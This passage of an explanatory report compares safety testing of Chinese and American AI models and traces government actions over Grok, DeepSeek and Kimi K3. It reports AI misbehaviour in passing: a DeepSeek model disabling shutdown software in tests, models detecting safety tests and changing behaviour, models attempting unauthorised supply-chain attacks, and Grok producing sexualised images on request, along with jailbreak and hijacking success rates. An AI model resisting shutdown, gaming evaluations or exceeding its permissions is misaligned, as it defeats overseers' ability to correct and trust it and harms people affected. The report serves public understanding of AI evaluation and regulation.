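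CAISI's set-up also gave the American models an advantage. CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with any extra filters that OpenAI and Anthropic add. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without added filters. CAISI said this set-up matches what people get when they host the model themselves, and warned that Z.ai's own service might produce different results.

This is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, since an attacker would choose the unfiltered version. But the test compared complete American products with a Chinese model alone, so the results are less useful to a business considering Z.ai's paid service than to one considering downloading the weights.

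### Kimi K3 and the difference between ability and safeguards

Testers can also measure how much damage a model could do without safeguards, and by that measure the American models are more dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

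The institutes also tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned a flaw into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

To measure full ability, the institutes switched off the filters around the American models, which ordinary users can't do. They also reported that K3's own safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Because the assessment did not test the American safeguards, it doesn't show that K3's were worse. It is good evidence that K3 was a weaker attacker and would help anyone who asked. Evidence that American products would have refused has to come from other tests, such as SaferAI's.

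News outlets emphasised different findings from the assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* focused on the capability gap, while TechInformed led with K3's completion of a simulated network attack. Both were accurate. K3 was less capable than its American rivals and also harder to control, because its developer was about to release its weights publicly.

### What governments publish about models from home

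CAISI has tested many American models, usually under agreements with their developers. According to MeriTalk, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before release, sometimes in classified settings, and the companies often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026.

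Few of those results are public. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. CAISI also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the subject of a technical post on agent hijacking, according to NIST. When CAISI studied hijacking again a year later, NIST singled out DeepSeek as more vulnerable than leading American models.

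Since 2025, CAISI's public reports on named models have mostly evaluated Chinese models and compared them with American ones. Besides DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and K3, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about eight months.

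Confidentiality makes sense for some of CAISI's work. A company that gives the government an unreleased model with its safeguards removed will expect the results to stay private, and publishing a weakness before the company has fixed it could help attackers. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test a Chinese model whose weights are online.

CAISI doesn't need permission to test an American chatbot that anyone can pay to use. It could have published a test of Grok 4 in the autumn of 2025, months before it had an agreement with xAI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which treats models differently based on nationality, helps explain why it didn't. CAISI says its instructions under the plan are to assess both American and foreign systems, but to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

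UK AISI is much more willing to publish unflattering results about American models. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It had also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. It has also published separate evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 is the only Chinese model named in the titles of its posts.

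None of those titles mentions Grok or Gemini, although UK AISI tested Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5. xAI published the institute's findings on Grok 4 in its model card, then deleted the institute's name from the card. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The institute therefore shows little favour to American companies in general, but its most visible criticism is of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that work most closely with it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, focuses on how abilities are changing across the field.

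In China, CAICT usually anonymises its results, which protects even the two models it rated high risk in July 2025. ChinAI found the detailed results for those two models in a later CAICT report, which did not name them. The same report mentions an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack.

CAICT does sometimes name models. For example, it reported with the Chinese company Ant Group that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. But companies register their models for its tests voluntarily, and CAICT issues certificates afterwards. Fewer companies might register if it named every failure.

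CAISI and CAICT both spare companies in their own countries most public embarrassment. CAISI publishes more overall, because it names Chinese models and prints American models' scores beside theirs. American readers can learn much more about GLM-5.2 from CAISI than Chinese readers can from CAICT. Neither institute offers a full public report on Grok.

Independent testing in China has recently become more open. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

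Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money from the company. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but its published comparison covered only those versions, so it doesn't show whether an American model would have done better. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities are also building their own safety benchmark, whose stated concerns include data leaks and made-up answers.

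### How the choice of models changes the gap

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows most clearly how much the choice of models affects the comparison, because it tested weak and strong models from both countries. The laboratory chose its 18 models to vary in size, openness, age and type. It did not include Grok, but Grok 4 came out only a day before the researchers stopped collecting models.

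In two of the tests, the researchers asked for dangerous biological information. One used 297 plainly harmful questions, and the other used 600 more realistic requests that took scientific knowledge to recognise as harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests that each of 11 of the models refused.

| Model | Country of developer | Plain questions | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 89.9 | 95.6 |
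| o4-mini | US | 100 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 42.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 100 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | US | 93.3 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 84.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 63.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | France | 66.3 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | China | 54.9 | 12.8 |

Counting each model once, the ten Western models refused an average of 63% of the realistic requests, and the eight Chinese models refused 25%. Without Anthropic's two models, the Western average is 55%, still more than double the Chinese one. Model size does not explain the gap either, since Meta's smallest model refused 74%. The Chinese laboratory behind the study had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad.

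The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared. R1-0528's refusal rate on the realistic requests was 45 percentage points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but only six points lower than GPT-4o's. It was 12 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B's and 32 points higher than that of Mistral's model. A tester could conclude that Chinese models have a serious safety problem from the Claude comparison alone, or that European models do from the Mistral comparison alone.

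The laboratory sorted risks into green, yellow and red zones, and found no model from either country in the red zone. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings "rhyme" with those of Western labs. For the February 2026 edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added Grok 4 and Chinese models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and others, but did not update the biology tests. *A Safety Report*, by a team led by Fudan University (Ma, Wang and colleagues), tested Grok 4.1 Fast alongside GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models. Chinese researchers have thus been more willing than CAISI to include Grok in their comparisons.

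American models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. In May 2026 Cisco, which has also tested Chinese models, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of 15 closed American models. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 8% of the time against the most resistant model and 88% against the least. The rate was 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was more than 50% for Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode, and turning that mode on cut the rate by 45 percentage points. A Chinese model would therefore compare far better with Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning than with Claude.

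The non-profit FAR.AI has found serious faults in both Chinese and American models. Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time, on subjects including biological weapons and terrorism. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the three models.

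A headline can suggest that only Chinese models have a problem even when testers found it in American models too. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research measured how often models recognised that they were in a safety test and changed their behaviour. It reported 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, nearly 80%. The Next Web's headline, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, mentioned only the Chinese models, but Chow (2026) reported the same research in the South China Morning Post under the headline *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

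Neo Research's results are also a reason for caution about every test described here, because a model that recognises a test may behave worse outside it. The problem was greatest on this measure for an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's models often score best among the American ones.

Some of the differences are real. Cisco, CAISI, FAR.AI and Neo Research all found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak, in tests that ran from January 2025 into 2026. Evidence from both Shanghai and Washington shows that Chinese open-weight models have tended to refuse dangerous biology requests less often than the leading American models. Z.ai's better results against hijacking show that a Chinese lab can close part of the gap.

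The tests do not support the broader claim that American models are safe and Chinese ones are not. The low American failure rates in CAISI's reports are for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They are weak evidence about models from xAI, Google or Meta, which have done much worse in other tests. CAISI has not published a comparison of GLM-5.2 and Grok, so its findings give a buyer no basis for choosing Grok over GLM-5.2.

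## Government responses to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is available on Elon Musk's social network X and as a separate app, has drawn more government action than any other Western AI product. Turkey blocked some of its posts in 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole chatbot in January 2026. The UK, the EU and France investigated it, and two American states sued its owner in November 2026. But by early December 2026 none of these three investigations into its output had ended in a penalty, and the US government had bought Grok for civilian and military use.

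### The posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and, four days later, apologised, blaming a change to the code around the model that was live for about 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. During that period, Grok's instructions told it not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, so users did not need a jailbreak to get these replies.

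Turkey reacted first. Grok had also insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and on 9 July an Ankara court blocked about 50 of its posts and prosecutors opened an investigation. They acted under a law that makes it a crime to insult the president, and their response had little to do with the antisemitism that had caused the outcry elsewhere.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok posted abuse about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he told a radio station. The Commission raised the posts with X but opened no formal case over them at the time. That December, it fined X €120 million for other faults, including what regulators considered the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand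 against X*).

### The US government as a customer

Six days after the posts, on 14 July, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had received one on the same scale in June. The department must have been planning the xAI contract before the scandal, but it did not postpone the announcement. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, questioning why xAI had won the contract and whether Grok was reliable enough for military work.

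On 25 September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that any agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their products for a dollar. In August, the consumer group Public Citizen and more than 30 other organisations had asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government. They made the strong argument that Grok did not meet the Trump administration's own recent order, which told agencies to buy only AI models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

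In December 2025 the Defense Department said it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for about three million military and civilian staff. On 12 January 2026, amid worldwide outrage over Grok's sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run inside the Pentagon's network. He said leading AI models would be on both its classified and unclassified systems. The British regulator Ofcom opened its investigation into X the same day.

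Advocacy groups wrote to the budget office again in early February, this time asking it to suspend Grok because of the images. Later that month Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed that Grok could be used in classified systems. In March Warren asked Hegseth what assurances xAI had given about Grok's safeguards and data handling before it received this access.

The government could fairly argue that a fault in a public image tool matters little to an official who uses Grok to summarise documents on a closed network. The complaint about July 2025 is more relevant to that official, because a change to Grok's instructions that month altered its answers about politics and history. An official who relies on a chatbot's summaries would want to know that this could not happen again.

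### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok often complied and posted the image publicly. It also made such images of children, sometimes showing them being physically hurt, as Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris, collected more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, along with 50,000 user requests. It found that 53% of the images containing people showed them in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

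The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including roughly 23,000 of children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. It used software to identify the sexualised images, and staff then checked those that appeared to show children.

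The second figure rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more than the sampling error, because CCDH counted people in swimwear as well as people in sexual poses. Some of these people had posted pictures of themselves in bikinis to begin with, and CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not determine how many people Grok had undressed without their consent.

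Vergnolle cites CCDH for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's figure, which is an estimate of sexualised images, not all of which would be illegal. Even a small fraction of 23,000 would still be a large number of crimes.

X first put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and by 15 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. X and xAI could therefore have limited the damage earlier. Vergnolle cites reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5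 million monthly users.

### Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February on condition that X kept its promises, and warned that it would block Grok again if the problem returned.

These were the strongest measures any government took against Grok over the images, and they came within about two weeks of the first reports. They were possible because communications regulators in both countries can cut off a service first and negotiate afterwards, so neither country had to work out what had gone wrong inside xAI before acting.

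### The British investigation

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the end of the week to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, update that assessment before making significant changes, and remove illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

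The Act covers X much better than it covers Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act generally applies to an image made by a chatbot only if users can share it with each other on the service, the chatbot searched the internet to make it, or it is pornographic. The Act therefore covers an image that Grok posts on X, but Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography.

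The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, can examine more of the product itself. It opened an investigation into X and xAI the same day, covering how they used personal data to develop and run Grok.

Ofcom also tested Grok. It announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, using accounts and devices its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation of the digital economy. On 14 October, Ofcom reported that accounts with no proof of age had still been able to access some pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

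Press reports made the case sound more advanced than it was. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the investigation as entering a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had broken the law. Citing Reuters, it adds that "investigative findings" showed that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

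Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no such finding. According to this official case page, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not yet established reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law, which it would need even to issue a provisional decision. The finding may come from tests that Reuters reporters ran and the news agency published early in the year. Those tests are evidence that X's fixes worked poorly at that time, but they are not a conclusion by Ofcom.

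### The EU and French investigations

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok features that would have a critical impact on those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 34, 35 and 42. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

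X's own risk reports may be the best evidence against it. The Act requires very large platforms to publish an annual report on the risks they create. Vergnolle studied X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concluded from the legal and technical connections between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. The Commission had not announced a decision when she published her article on 3 December.

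France is pursuing a criminal case that began before the image scandal and covers much more than Grok. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened it in January 2025, after a lawmaker complained that X had biased its algorithms. The case was extended to Holocaust denial in November 2025 and to sexual deepfakes in January 2026, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, and later wrote that this was false, according to Petrequin (2026) in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*.

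Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Associated Press, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews on 20 April, but Musk did not attend. On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This is a step towards a trial, but it is not a conviction. If they fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

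French prosecutors listed nine suspected offences. Only the last, Holocaust denial, mentions Grok. Two others concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and the rest involve issues such as personal data, private messages and manipulation of X's systems. Much of the case would exist without Grok, so citing it as punishment for an unsafe AI model could mislead.

In August, Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, repeated the call for charges in a book about to go on sale (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). X had called the investigation "politically motivated" from the start, and a prosecutor's book about a case that is still open is unlikely to change that view.

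### American states and private plaintiffs

California opened an investigation into Grok's sexual deepfakes in January, and senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. But states did not sue until 23 November, when Virginia and Oregon filed separate, coordinated cases against SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. The states accuse the company of promoting Grok's "spicy mode" without proper safeguards and misleading people about its safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

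Chen (2026) reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* that both states are relying on consumer protection law. They must therefore show that the company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly, not that it built a dangerous model. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The total could be very small or very large, depending on whether the court counts each image, each affected customer or each misleading statement as a violation.

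Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX replied that users who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. This may be true of some users, but in January a short public request was often enough to get such an image.

In August a victim of child sexual abuse sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its AI on images of her abuse. Her claim is more far-reaching than a complaint about safeguards, because better filters would not resolve it. Jonniaux (2026) writes in *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* that this was the first such case to challenge the model itself instead of its safeguards.

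The main official actions over Grok's output were as follows.

| Date | Event | Authority | Legal basis | Action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Insults to Turkey's president | Ankara court | Law against insulting the president | Blocked about 50 posts | Block ordered within a day |
| July 2025 | Abuse of Polish politicians | Polish digital ministry | EU Digital Services Act | Complaint to the Commission | No penalty announced |
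| 10 January 2026 | Sexualised images | Indonesian communications ministry | Rules for online services | Blocked Grok | Lifted 1 February, with conditions |
| 11 January 2026 | Sexualised images | Malaysian communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok | Lifted 23 January |
| 12 January 2026 | Sexualised images | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X | Open, narrowed in October |
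| January 2026 | Sexualised images | California attorney general | State law | Investigation | No lawsuit as of 23 November |
| 26 January 2026 | Sexualised images | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X | Open |
| 6 May 2026 | Images, Holocaust denial and other matters | Paris prosecutor | Criminal law | Case sent to judges | Open |
| 23 November 2026 | Sexualised images | Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection law | Lawsuits | Pending |

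### Why the investigations take so long

When Ofcom opened its investigation into X, the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims would "not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*). Eleven months later the case was still open. Ofcom had told the public in February to expect the investigation to take months. It must demand documents, analyse them, set out a provisional decision and let X respond in full before it can reach a final one. If it had skipped a step, X could have used the omission to overturn a fine in court.

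Regulators enforcing the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act also have to prove more than the appearance of illegal images. They are judging whether X assessed the risks properly and took adequate steps to reduce them. Anyone with an X account could see the images in January, but the evidence of how the company prepared is in its internal records.

The Commission's other cases have been slower. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). These findings are not final, and Meta can still inspect the file and reply.

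The Commission took about as long with TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, as it did with Meta. It opened the TikTok case in February 2024 and reached a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole" effect of the video feed almost three years later, in November 2026 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). So ten months without a decision on Grok is not evidence that the Commission is going easy on Musk, or that it is harder on Chinese companies.

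These cases are still too slow for the problem. Most of the images CCDH counted appeared in under two weeks, and X had changed Grok before the Commission opened its investigation. Public pressure and the threat of action probably did more to stop the images than any legal ruling could have in that time. Rulings matter more for what X and other companies do before launching their next feature.

### American pressure on European regulators

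The US government has defended Musk's companies against European authorities in at least two cases. In April, the Justice Department refused to help the French investigation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Petrequin. In its letter, the department accused France of trying to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" in order to regulate a social media company. Musk welcomed the refusal. French prosecutors had also asked American authorities to investigate whether someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing.

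In September the Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine. Cook and Chan report that an assistant attorney general, Brett Shumate, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws to protect its citizens and was ready to defend the fine. The fine does not concern Grok's images, but a ruling that the Commission had no authority over X would also help the company in the Grok case.

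American officials have also put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act. It accused all five of promoting censorship. One of the campaigners was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH. The bans came before CCDH's study of Grok, so they were not a response to it.

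Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from the US administration to scale back enforcement. The effect of that pressure is harder to show. The Commission opened the Grok investigation seven weeks after it had fined X and angered the US government. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to fix the faults behind the fine and called them an important step in the right direction. A regulator might accept such fixes because they were good enough or because it wanted to avoid further conflict, and outsiders can't tell which.

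Chinese companies might reasonably object to the help American developers can get from Washington. An American developer in trouble in Europe can hope that the US Justice Department will intervene in court, and the US government is also its customer. This is an advantage, but it does not make the European rules themselves more lenient for Western labs.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

In May 2026, while the Commission was still investigating X under existing law, European lawmakers agreed to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The agreement followed global outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the ban was added to the AI Act's list of forbidden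 practices and took effect on 2 December. Breaches of that list can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers apps built to undress people, but it also forbids companies to put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general chatbot with weak safeguards could therefore break the ban even if its maker never intended that use. The rule applies to AI systems whether or not they are part of a social network, so it can cover the standalone Grok app or a Chinese company's image generator in a way that the Digital Services Act may not.

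The EU regulation that banned nudification tools also gave companies up to 16 more months to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), so lawmakers were not simply becoming stricter. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban more than it needed to enforce its existing laws. Her criticism is strongest for Grok on X, which an older law already covers, and weaker for separate apps.

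### Illegal content and missing safety reports

Most of the investigations and lawsuits above concern what Grok produced, how X handled it or what the companies told their customers. Some also concern how X and xAI used personal data, or what xAI trained its AI on. None is about the missing system card for Grok 4. Publishing one was customary, but no law clearly required it in July 2025, so regulators had no clear legal basis to punish xAI for leaving it out.

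The Commission's question about whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok's features comes closest to a case about missing safety documentation. But X has to send that assessment because it is a very large platform. A developer of the same model without such a platform would not have to send the Commission one, whether the developer was American or Chinese.

In Virginia's lawsuit, Attorney General Jay Jones says that xAI and X repeatedly told consumers they were protected when they were not, as quoted by Stanciuc. A company that promises safety, including through voluntary commitments, can be sued for failing to deliver it, while a company that says nothing gives consumer lawyers fewer grounds to sue.

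The many investigations into Grok and the quiet reception of Kimi K2 do not show that governments are tougher on Western labs, because Grok had published sexual images of children, while Moonshot had left out a report. TikTok is a fairer comparison because it also puts content in front of millions of people, and it has faced the Commission's case and a French criminal investigation into videos that promote suicide. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot within weeks of its rise in January 2025, but mostly over data and security, where officials can often act on a suspected risk without first proving harm.

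## Bans and restrictions imposed on security grounds

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all restricted DeepSeek's chatbot within four weeks of R1's release in January 2025. All four were worried about users' data, and none gave the model's own safety as a reason.

The US government has since used security powers against American models as well. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

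### DeepSeek in early 2025

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Three other governments restricted DeepSeek soon after.

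| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | No adequate answer about what data DeepSeek collected and where it stored it |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Government agencies and critical infrastructure told not to use DeepSeek | Data crossing borders and leaking, a threat to national information security |
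| Australia | 4 February | Removal from all federal government devices | Unacceptable security risk from the data collected and a foreign government's power to demand it |
| South Korea | 15 February | New downloads of the app suspended | Unclear handling of personal data and transfers to other companies |

All four restrictions therefore concerned data transfer or state access, not how R1 responded to dangerous requests. Cisco published its test, which R1 failed completely, during the same few weeks, and the governments could have cited it but did not.

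South Korea's case shows how little such a restriction does for a model's safety. In April its privacy regulator said that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy but did not have to make R1 harder to jailbreak before the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

An Italian consumer case dealt more directly with the model's behaviour. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened proceedings because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

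Worries about data apply to DeepSeek's own service, which runs on servers in China, but mostly disappear when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. The China specialist Samm Sacks, quoted by Semafor, argued in 2026 that what matters is who owns and operates the server. Microsoft made the same distinction: it began offering R1 on its own cloud service in January 2025, but in May its president, Brad Smith, told US senators that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app.

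The restrictions covered the app but not downloaded copies of R1, which are at least as easy to misuse. That distinction is therefore a poor guide for a user concerned about jailbreaks.

There is little sign that Italy singled out DeepSeek for being Chinese, since it had treated American companies in much the same way. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, citing a data leak, no legal basis for collecting training data and no age checks. OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024. The regulator had also blocked Replika, a companion chatbot from a Californian company.

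The bans in Taiwan and Australia are harder to compare because they rest partly on which government could obtain users' data. Australia insisted that DeepSeek's nationality was not the reason for the ban. But American companies must also hand over data when their government lawfully demands it, and Australia did not ban ChatGPT from all federal devices. Australian officials might answer that the United States, unlike China, is an ally. That answer concerns the risk of espionage rather than whether ChatGPT or DeepSeek is the safer chatbot.

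### The threat of sanctions after Kimi K3

Washington first objected to Kimi K3 on cybersecurity grounds, then soon raised other complaints. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026. Four days later, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described renewed interest in banning Chinese models, with cybersecurity as the stated concern. Such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

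On 22 July American officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. According to CTV News, the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were using advanced American chips illegally. Baptista reports an allegation that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such systems in Thailand.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned of possible financial sanctions or placement on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict companies' access to American technology. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited its own changes to the model's architecture.

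Only the cybersecurity complaint is about the danger of the model itself. The distillation complaint is about who owns a model's output, and the chip investigation is about export law, so Moonshot could have met every safety standard discussed so far and still faced both. The British and American institutes had found K3 less capable at cyberattacks than the best American models, though its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting them.

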